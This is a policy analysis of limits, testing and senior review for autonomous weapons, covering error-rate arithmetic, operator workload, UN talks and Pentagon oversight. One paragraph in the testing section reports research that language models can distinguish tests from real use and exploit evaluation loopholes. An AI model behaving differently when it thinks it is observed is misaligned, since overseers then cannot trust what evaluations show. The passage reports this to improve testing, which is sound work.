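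Restricting a system to places without civilians may be the simplest limit to set at sea or in open desert. Elsewhere, someone has to know when anybody last checked the area and whether the number of civilians there changes with the time of day. A road can be empty at midnight and full of commuters at seven. People also flee from fighting into places that were empty when the planners studied them. The commander needs a recent observation and some reason to expect the area to stay clear of civilians until the last possible attack.

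### Why a limit per weapon is not enough

Suppose every weapon stays inside these limits and 1 per cent of its engagements are wrongful. The expected number of wrongful engagements is:

weapons × engagements per weapon × error rate

As in the earlier example of a growing drone force, this gives 0.1 expected mistakes for 10 single-shot weapons and 10 for 1,000. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in an operation rises from about 10 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent. To reduce the larger force's expected mistakes to 0.1, the weapons' maker would have to cut the error rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

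A commander who cannot improve a weapon can still limit the expected number of wrongful engagements by capping the number of attacks. If she will accept no more than one expected wrongful engagement per operation and the error rate is 1 per cent, she can allow 100 attacks, whether 100 weapons attack once each or 25 weapons attack four times each. The order should therefore cap the total attacks by all the weapons, and units that share an area should share the cap. Otherwise five battalions could each stay within a limit of 100 and make 500 attacks between them.

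Another difficulty with the 1 per cent figure is that an error rate per engagement depends on what the weapon meets as well as on how good it is. A weapon might attack 90 per cent of the missile launchers it sees and mistake 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. In an area with 10 launchers and 100 lorries, it would make about nine correct attacks and one wrongful one, so a tenth of its attacks would be wrong. If nine of the launchers drove away, the same weapon would make about 0.9 correct attacks and still one wrongful one, so more than half of its attacks would be wrong. A commander therefore has to ask which mixture of objects the testers assumed.

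### When weapons fail together

A thousand drones with the same recognition model may all make the same mistake, whereas people who operate separate guns make partly separate ones. Snow on a vehicle's roof, a faulty software update or a well-made decoy could fool every drone exposed to it. The worst case can therefore be far worse even if the average number of mistakes stays the same.

The table compares two hypothetical forces of 1,000 single-shot weapons, each with a 1 per cent error rate. In the first, every weapon errs independently. In the second, conditions in one operation out of a hundred make every weapon err, and no weapon errs in the other 99.

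| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful attacks per operation | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of 100 or more | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

Real forces would fall between the two columns. The second force would probably look better for a long time, because it has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 operations without a mistake, but when it does fail, it makes 1,000 mistakes in one operation.

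Using two different models only partly reduces the risk. If half the weapons run each model, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of total failure, the chance that all 1,000 weapons fail drops to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least 500 fail rises to about 2 per cent. The models may also share training data, in which case they could fail together.

A commander can limit the damage more directly by releasing weapons in batches. If she launches 50 and checks what they hit before releasing the next 50, a shared failure should cause at most 50 wrongful attacks. This takes time and sacrifices surprise, and it works only if someone can see the results. Even so, a cap on how many weapons with the same model may attack before anyone checks the results would be a useful addition to the usual operating limits.

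### How many weapons one person can watch

An operator-supervised weapon is supposed to offer a second safeguard, because somebody can stop an attack that the limits wrongly allow. How many weapons that person can watch follows from how long a check takes and how often each weapon engages:

largest number = (time between engagements ÷ time per check) × share of time spent checking

If a check takes 15 seconds and each weapon engages once every ten minutes, one operator can check at most 40 weapons (600 ÷ 15 = 40). This assumes that she spends every second checking and that the engagements arrive exactly 15 seconds apart. She would have no time to look at a map, answer her commander or spend longer on a difficult picture, so the real limit is lower even with perfect spacing. If she can spend 70 per cent of her time on checks, the limit is 28.

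Engagements won't arrive at even intervals. If 28 weapons engage at random moments, there is roughly an even chance that another alert will arrive during any 15-second check. With ten weapons, the chance is about one in five. If all 28 weapons reach an enemy column and find targets within the same minute, the operator can check four of them, and the other 24 will fire unchecked.

The delay between an alert and the shot matters more here than the average workload. If each weapon waits 30 seconds before firing, the operator can check only two simultaneous engagements in time, even if the rest of her shift is quiet. A force could stagger its attacks or make the weapons hold fire until she reaches them. Holding fire would restore her control, but she would then be approving each target instead of supervising, and the weapons would lose much of the speed that made them attractive.

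Experiments have produced very different ratios because they gave operators different jobs. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Each participant handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and both performance and situational awareness fell markedly at 16. The results also suggested that performance suffers when operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, the share used above.

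At the other extreme, *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) found that one person could. In field trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one commander directed more than 100 drones and ground vehicles around a mock town. The commander's estimated workload passed the overload threshold at times, but only briefly. However, the commander gave orders to groups and did not check individual attacks.

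Combat use has been more modest. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit using swarm software typically sent out three drones with a crew of three, for a job that would otherwise have taken nine people. A manufacturer's claim that one operator can control 100 drones may be true of steering them, but a drafter should ask how many drones one operator can oversee and still stop a wrongful attack in time, at the busiest moment the force expects.

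### When the radio link fails

All of these ceilings fall to zero if the operator loses contact. The enemy has a strong reason to jam the link, and jamming is a major reason armies want weapons that can finish an attack by themselves. If the link fails mid-mission, a supervised weapon becomes unsupervised without anyone deciding that it should.

The 2012 directive dealt with part of this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets after communications failed. A redraft could set the same default for operator-supervised weapons, so that a drone that loses contact breaks off, flies home or waits somewhere safe. But an enemy could then disarm a whole swarm with a jammer, a serious risk that a commander may reasonably refuse to accept in some operations. She should then have to approve the weapons as unsupervised from the start, with a smaller area,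 a shorter time and fewer attacks than she would allow if an operator were watching. She shouldn't be able to justify wide limits by citing an operator she expects to lose contact with the weapons.

Commanders can't notify a drone of a ceasefire while it can't receive messages. Any period without communications therefore needs a separate time limit, which the drone must be able to enforce with its own clock.

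### Missile defence

Missile defence is the clearest case for deciding in advance. A ship's radar may not detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon, about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second the missile arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 28. Checking eight missiles for 15 seconds each would take two minutes, so if the crew had to approve every shot, several missiles could hit the ship before the crew finished checking.

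The captain can instead decide when to switch the defences to automatic, when to switch them off, and what speeds, heights and directions count as a threat. These limits can be very tight because the targets come to the ship, have nobody aboard and behave like little else in the sky. The weapon covers a few kilometres, often over open water, and the crew can watch it. A captain who has set such limits can foresee almost every kind of engagement that may follow.

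Limits set in advance can still fail by allowing a weapon to fire at something it shouldn't. In February 1991, after Iraq fired a missile at American ships in the Gulf, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The automatic gun on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. Five years later, during an exercise, the same type of gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The two aviators ejected safely. Investigators later blamed an officer who had ordered the crew to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's engagement zone.

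Advocates of other autonomous weapons also sometimes overstate how much this case supports those weapons. A drone searching a province for lorries is not reacting to an incoming missile. Its commander could often delay the attack or ask for another picture, and many more civilian objects would resemble its target. The lack-of-time argument applies only when waiting would be deadly, so a drafter should tie the exception to defence against an attack in progress rather than to a list of "defensive" weapons.

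### The UN draft and the November decision

Governments have tried to agree on limits like these at the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The fullest wording appears in the *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). It asks states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of autonomous engagements. The draft also says states should keep the weapons inside a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects. It says weapons should not be able to change their mission significantly without a person's involvement, and people should be able to deactivate them in time or rely on them to disable themselves.

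The draft gave no figures and used "should" for these measures. Its reference to "the scale of the operation" leaves room for a limit on the whole force, but the draft did not mention how many weapons one person may supervise or how many may share a model.

By August 2026, the draft text had dropped its restriction to military objectives by nature, according to the ICRC's working paper. It still limited scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged delegates to keep those limits. The experts adopted their report by consensus early on 5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility in areas including human judgment.

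In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch lists what was removed in the final bargaining and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The operating limits are not on that list. At a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the experts' chair said the adopted report still specified how people exercise control and judgment, according to a machine-made transcript.

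One of the cuts does weaken the limits. The final report dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* mentions participants who complained in January that parts of this language were missing. It had returned by the July draft, but negotiators then removed it again. A commander who sets an area and a time limit is relying on a prediction of what the weapon will do inside them. If nobody has to make the weapon predictable, she may comply with every limit without knowing what she has approved.

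The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

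Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The people rewriting the American directive will therefore have no new treaty to guide their choice of limits until at least 2028. They do have a list that the United States has discussed for three years and allowed to go forward in some form, and they could put figures to it now.

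### Whether limits set in advance count as judgment

Diplomats agree more readily on the limits than on what the limits achieve. Under the broad American view, a commander who sets careful limits has already exercised judgment. In a session on 4 September, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and judgment do not require constant direct human control at every phase, according to a machine-generated UN transcript. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorized earlier. Russia went further at the later meeting and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

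A good practical argument for having humans decide in advance is that a planner with two days and a team of analysts may judge an attack far better than an operator with 15 seconds and a jammed radio. Armies have also long accepted some delay between the decision to attack and the strike. A cruise missile, for example, can fly for an hour after launch.

The crew of a cruise missile normally knows which building it will hit. The ICRC objects that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target. The user approves a description, and the weapon finds something that fits it. Campaigners conclude that nobody has judged the attack itself, even if the description was judged carefully.

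Mines are a closer comparison than cruise missiles, because the person who lays a mine doesn't know who or what will set it off. Treaties have allowed decisions in advance for some weapons, but only with exact limits on how long those decisions last. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, a 1996 protocol to the weapons convention requires at least 90 per cent to destroy themselves within 30 days and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days.

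The UN drafts on autonomous weapons similarly suggest that setting limits can be part of controlling an attack but doesn't count as choosing the target. Under the December text, a weapon remained autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, yet the text also listed limits on targets, time and area as ways to ensure human judgment and control. On 4 September, the experts' chair said that attackers select the target when they identify a particular formation, but not when they set a category within which the system picks its targets.

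Whether deciding in advance is enough should depend on what the limits permit. Before launch, a commander could ask her staff to describe the worst attack the limits permit, then decide whether she would approve that attack if it were the only one. If she sends a weapon to look for warships for one hour in a stretch of sea that shipping has avoided for weeks, the worst permitted attack may be on a warship with a fishing boat close by, and she can weigh that risk. If she sends the same weapon to look for lorries in a city for a day, the worst permitted attack could be on a lorry that is outside a school, beside a bread queue, or full of refugees. She cannot weigh all of these possibilities in advance, and she has not judged any particular attack just because she expects most of them to be acceptable.

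This test would allow many uses that armed forces defend, including most missile defence and some radar hunting. It would not satisfy campaigners who want a person to control every attack. They could reply that commanders under pressure will imagine a convenient worst case. They would sometimes be right, which is a reason to have someone outside the commander's staff write the description.

### When a commander's judgment expires

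A judgment made in advance should apply only as long as the facts behind it hold. In a hypothetical case, a commander approves attacks on mobile launchers in a valley because it contains no civilians, and there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that civilians will enter. After nine hours, about as long as a Harpy can fly, the chance that the valley is still free of civilians is only 63 per cent. If she wants to be 90 per cent sure, she has to end the mission after about two hours. For a fixed radar on a remote island, the chance of a relevant change might be 0.1 per cent an hour, and her reason for approving the attack would still be 99 per cent likely to hold after nine hours. The weapon's endurance is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how long a commander should let it search.

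Events can also invalidate a judgment before its time limit expires. The bus in the ICRC's example may return to its ordinary route, or a tank formation may scatter before the weapons arrive. A ceasefire may begin, or the fourth radar may stop transmitting and leave little military reason to attack the fifth. The legal duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful does little good if nobody is watching, or if the person watching can't communicate with the weapon.

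A weapon that flies for nine hours may still be searching for a target after the shift of the officer who approved the attack has ended. Her replacement then takes over an attack he has not judged. The revised standard could require him to read the limits and the reasons for them at the start of his shift, and then either confirm the limits or recall the weapon.

A drafter could put most of this into a few sentences:

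An authorization to use an autonomous weapon system must state the target type, the area, the end time and the facts about civilians on which it relies. It must also set a maximum for the total number of attacks by all the weapons it covers. The authorization ends immediately when that maximum is reached or when the responsible commander learns that one of the facts about civilians has changed. Weapons that cannot receive an order to stop may continue only for a period that the commander approved for use without communications.

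The third sentence is weak because a commander who avoids looking will never learn that anything has changed. The text should therefore also require someone to check the facts at intervals based on how quickly those facts go out of date. That might mean every half hour for the valley and once a day for the island. If nobody can make a check, the authorization should end when that check is due.

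## Testing whether the standard is met

The limits a commander sets in advance depend on error rates that somebody has to measure. In the earlier examples, the number of attacks she could allow depended on an assumed error rate of 1 per cent. The human-judgment standard needs testing too, because software can have a very low error rate while the people in charge of it approve everything it proposes.

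### What the 2023 directive requires

Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Engineers run developmental tests while the design can still change. In operational tests, ordinary military users then try the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The Department of Defense requires all four for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how it buys them. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", probe the weapon's resistance to cyberattack and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

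These measures should provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, but the directive doesn't give a figure for "sufficient". It does require the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A revised directive could require that official to state each weapon's thresholds before its tests begin.

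The directive's glossary lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, alongside jamming and decoys, so a test without people leaves out two of these causes. For weapons that need senior review, officials must also verify before fielding that the controls, tactics and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. The word "allow" makes this requirement easy to satisfy. If one well-rested crew stops one bad attack, that shows the system allows judgment, but not how often crews exercise it.

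### When the machine is right and the crew is wrong

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and took it for a fighter. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress may have played a major part in the crew's misreading of its data. Testing Aegis without its crew would therefore not have revealed the problem.

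A medical experiment has measured a similar gap. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than a control group without them. Testing only the models would not have predicted this result. The figures wouldn't carry over to a targeting cell, because the models dated from 2024 and the participants were members of the public, not trained officers.

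### Testing operators and machine together

A single accuracy score can hide whether the operators contributed anything. In a hypothetical test, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. One crew approves all 1,000 and is right 98 per cent of the time. Another crew prevents 15 wrongful attacks by refusing 15 of the wrong targets, but it also refuses 15 sound ones, so it too makes 20 mistakes and scores 98 per cent. Testers therefore have to report wrongful approvals and mistaken refusals separately.

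A useful test would take ordinary crews, not the manufacturer's instructors, and put them through full shifts under conditions like these:

| Condition | What the crew faces | What testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Proposals at the busiest rate the force expects, then at twice that rate | Time per decision, and wrong targets approved at each rate |
| Deception | Decoys, false reports and old labels on buildings that have changed | Which evidence the crew opened before deciding |
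| Degraded communications | Delayed pictures, then a lost link in the middle of an attack | How soon the crew noticed, and whether the weapon did what they expected |

Crews should also work some sessions without the software's recommendations, while testers run the software alone on the same files. If the crew and software together let through as many wrong targets as the software alone, the crew's approval adds no protection against those errors.

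Testers can assess judgment indirectly by finding out whether evidence changes a decision. They could give half the crews a target file in which the latest image shows a playground, and the other half the same file without the playground. If 94 per cent approve the first version and 96 per cent the second, the playground made almost no difference. Another method comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of a situation. Testers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operators what is happening and what will happen next. An operator who can't answer is not supervising the weapon, even if it hits the right target.

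The record of each decision should show the software version, the screen contents, what the operator opened and for how long, and what she decided and why. Officials should write down what counts as failure before the test starts.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly take as an upper bound the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

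(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. The earlier force of 1,000 weapons needed a rate of one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 clean trials to support.

The weapon's true failure rate may be well below 1 per cent, but 300 trials without a failure are too few to show that. A weapon that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, and so would not meet a stricter limit, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a 1 per cent limit from about 300 to about 470. If engineers then fix the fault, the count should start again because the software has changed.

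Trials with people are rarely independent. If 20 crews each handle 15 engagements, there are 300 trials, but a badly trained crew may repeat the same mistake in all 15 of its own. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per crew and r measures how alike a crew's results are. With an assumed r of 0.2, the 300 trials count as about 79 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3.8 per cent. Using 100 crews for three engagements each would lower it to 1.4 per cent.

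The test also needs many planted false targets. A team that catches 40 out of 50 scores 80 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. If it catches 400 out of 500, the range narrows to between 76 and 83 per cent.

### The limits of a clean record

The bound applies only to the software and conditions tested. In its June memorandum, the White House defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Three thousand failure-free trials in a desert measure reliability there, but not in a snowy forest. If all 3,000 took place on one clear afternoon, they count as little more than one trial of how the system performs in different weather.

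Enemies also choose the conditions a weapon faces. A decoy that appears in one trial out of 10,000 will hardly affect the measured failure rate, but an enemy who learns that it fools the weapon can put one on every road. In a letter, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) raises the possibility that adversaries will cause friendly fire or civilian deaths to get allies to restrict American bases. Testers need a separate team that tries to fool both the weapon and its crew. They should report that team's findings separately, because averaging them into the failure rate would hide them.

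A memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 tells officials to use existing test results to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also allows interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Reusing results makes sense when neither the software nor the conditions have changed, such as when two services want the same jammer for similar bases. But results for a gun tested on an empty range would be poor evidence for using it beside a civilian airport.

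### Simulation and frequent updates

Simulation lets engineers run an attack 100,000 times with different light, dust and decoys, then spend their live trials on the combinations that caused failures. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 per cent, but only for the simulated world. Testers can check how closely that world matches the real one by predicting the results of live trials before they run them. They can't simulate a decoy that nobody has thought of. Simulated people are also a poor substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with human participants.

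Frequent model updates make live testing much harder because each version needs its own trials. At 100 trials a day, testers need 30 days to complete 3,000. If the contractor delivers a new version every two weeks, testers will never finish evaluating one version before the next replaces it.

The directive requires testers to ensure, after initial operational testing, that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features". A new recognition model could start misidentifying school buses as troop carriers even though the off switch and the area limit still work. Other passages call for testing any changes but don't specify how much testing is needed.

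A practical compromise is to run a fixed library of recorded cases through each version and have people examine every case where the new model's answer differs from the old one's. If 12 of 3,000 answers differ, reviewers can study all 12 in an afternoon and then run a smaller set of live trials on whatever has changed. Testers should hide part of the library from the developers so they can't tune the model to pass. The force should keep the tested version for the whole operation unless it has to fix something dangerous.

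Another problem is that some language models can tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, it has since become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This hardly matters for a drone's image-recognition model, but it makes good behaviour in an exercise weaker evidence of how an agent that plans strikes will behave in real use. Testers should compare the agent's behaviour in exercises with logs from real operations.

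### The test methods ordered by NSPM-11

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI to two White House officials. It called for publishing the methods only "where appropriate", and no public version had appeared by early December. The agencies may still have met the deadline, since they could have submitted classified methods.

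The methods may not help with the human-judgment standard. The memorandum mentions maintaining high-security AI systems and checking that they conform to requirements, but not testing their operators. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it", and includes independent evaluation and a dedicated test range among those means. The memorandum calls for a plan that includes such a range, if money is available. The department could at least publish how it defines a failure and how many trials it requires, since neither would reveal a particular weapon's weaknesses.

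### The Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, gives Congress and the defense secretary independent assessments of whether weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the number had risen back to 45 by that September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in one year, though some had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast track for fielding new equipment. Staff told the auditors that they were covering more weapons, often outside their expertise. The auditors warned that weapons could reach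 troops with undocumented faults but identified no case of this.

The administration then proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $336.1 million enacted for fiscal year 2026 and $112.4 million requested for 2027.

Congress has objected to the staff cuts but has not settled the matter. In June 2025, House appropriators asked Hegseth to explain them (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). Congress then kept the office's 2026 funding within 4 per cent of the previous year's level. A Senate committee report prompted GAO's audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which raised the question of whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes.

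The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The administration's budget would cut the office's funding to a third of its present level. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators released their own 2027 bill on 16 November, while the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Such laws generally continue the previous year's funding, so the proposed cut had not yet taken effect.

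The public can also see less of the office's work. The office has put its reports, including ones that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Pentagon access card, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports online. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold the details of a decoy that works, but a poor one for withholding whether testers tried any decoys.

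### Replacing judgment with a performance standard

Good tests would also make a more radical proposal possible, which is to drop the requirement for human judgment wherever machines make fewer mistakes than people. If people wrongly attack 3 per cent of the time and a machine 1 per cent, requiring people to decide causes 20 more wrongful attacks in every thousand. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), saying that robots need not shoot first to protect themselves and don't act out of fear or anger.

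Adding a person does not always help, either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A drafter who cares about civilians has to take this seriously, because the families of people killed in an attack may not care how carefully somebody judged it.

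Testing a machine against a performance standard requires a human error rate for comparison, and no good one is publicly available. Arkin cited a US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, but the survey measured attitudes, not mistaken attacks. Operational records are little help while the Pentagon withholds investigations such as the one into Minab. The department could measure the rate in joint tests, but these would need many trials. If people err in 2 per cent of cases and a machine in 1 per cent, testers need about 2,300 trials of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The people tested would also need a realistic amount of time and evidence, since a machine can easily beat an officer who has only five seconds to decide.

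Even a sound comparison would cover only questions with a correct answer. Testers can find out whether a vehicle was a missile launcher, but not whether destroying it was worth the expected deaths of four people in the house next door. *Unreliable Protection* (Statman et al., 2020) found that military officers and academic experts disagreed widely about how much civilian harm was proportionate in such cases. Testers could score a machine by how often it matched the majority, but that would measure agreement with a panel, not whether its choices were right. Human inconsistency is still a good argument for giving commanders clearer guidance.

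The proposal also leaves unclear who is accountable for a wrongful attack. If officials accept a 1 per cent error rate, the officer who launches the weapon can point to the test report, and the tester can reply that the weapon performed as promised. Governments would still owe compensation for unlawful attacks, and people already accept automatic devices that sometimes kill, such as airbags. But a family whose house was destroyed can reasonably expect someone to explain why it was attacked, and an average error rate doesn't explain an individual attack.

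Having a person approve each target doesn't guarantee that someone can fairly be held responsible for mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. An officer with five seconds to review each target would be in that position. It is fair to hold her responsible for an approval only if tests of crews and the system together have shown that crews with her workload and evidence catch errors.

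A measured error rate is therefore better as an additional requirement than as a replacement for judgment. The revised text could read: "No system may select targets without a person's approval unless tests in comparable conditions show that it makes fewer wrongful attacks than trained crews. Even if a system passes those tests, a named commander must decide whether an attack is proportionate and answer for that decision." For missile defence over empty sea, the commander could decide quickly, because identification is most of the problem. In a town, judging proportionality would be harder than identifying targets, and the commander would still have to do it even if the machine never misidentified a vehicle.

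## Designing the review of weapons before and after fielding

For most weapons, the armed service that buys them decides whether the weapon and its crew make few enough mistakes in testing. For some autonomous weapons, the 2023 directive also requires three top officials to approve the weapon before full development begins, and three to approve it again before troops use it.

### How a weapon goes through senior review

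If the Army wanted a drone that could search a valley for rocket launchers and attack them without human approval, the program's managers could first ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether the drone needs senior review. According to the Department of Defense, the group has members from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, law, AI and operational testing, and from the Joint Staff. It advises managers on likely problems and supports the officials who decide, but it has no vote and no separate seat for specialists in civilian harm.

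The drone selects its own targets and fits none of the exemptions, so the Army must send a request to the under secretary for policy. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. They check seven points, including whether the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to things that aren't targets. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the reviewers check seven more points against test results. They must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. The directive sets no deadline for either review.

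Early experiments need no senior approval. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. In major programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department bought it, so a prototype sent to war still needs the review required before fielding.

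Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, as are operator-supervised defences of crewed ships and bases. The 2023 reissue widened the exemption for base defence to include networked weapons located elsewhere. Breaking Defense pointed out that a remote supervisor could then lose the network connection to a weapon that can still fire. Jammers and other weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

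The exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is the hardest to justify. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robotic dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. The cannon would need no senior approval as long as it fired only at equipment, but enemy tanks count as equipment and usually have people inside. A supply robot is worth less than a tank crew, so protecting it is a weak reason to skip a review. Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could also pass as "defending" the drone. A redraft could limit the exemption to weapons that fire only at incoming munitions and uncrewed attackers.

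### Waivers for urgent military need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive them, so a reviewer can request a waiver of their own review. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency is over.

Under a waiver, the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment, and the service must still test it and obtain a legal review. But the top officials no longer have to confirm that any of this has happened.

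Some power to waive review is reasonable. If an enemy starts using a new drone against American troops, a defence available next week may be worth more than a thoroughly reviewed one available months later. A redraft could keep the power and add: "A waiver covers one named operation and ends after 90 days unless the senior reviewers have approved the weapon." The 90 days is a placeholder. Having an end date matters more than its exact length, because without one, a weapon that entered service in an emergency could stay there for ten years without a review.

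### The separate legal review

Lawyers must also review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the department buys or modifies, including those exempt from senior review. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether its design would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that no one could direct it at a lawful target. For weapons in senior review, the department's general counsel helps coordinate a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

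A weapon can pass this review and still fail the human-judgment standard. For example, an accurate missile system may be lawful as a weapon even if it gives its crew only two seconds to react. Lawyers also judge the weapon in its expected use, but an autonomous weapon may be lawful to use in empty desert and unlawful to use in a market town. Their opinion should therefore state the conditions they assumed, such as the target types, the density of civilians and the software version. A commander who wants to use the weapon outside those conditions would then know that she needs a new opinion.

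### What the public record shows

In 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean that no proposed weapon met the criteria, or that the department had waived the review for any that did. The more advanced projects may also have been experiments that had not yet reached the first review.

Officials became less forthcoming after Directive 3000.09 was reissued in 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes a senior Pentagon specialist who confirmed in August 2023 that the department had begun using the review process but indicated that the details were classified. The next month, a spokesperson again declined to discuss any particular weapon and gave no reason.

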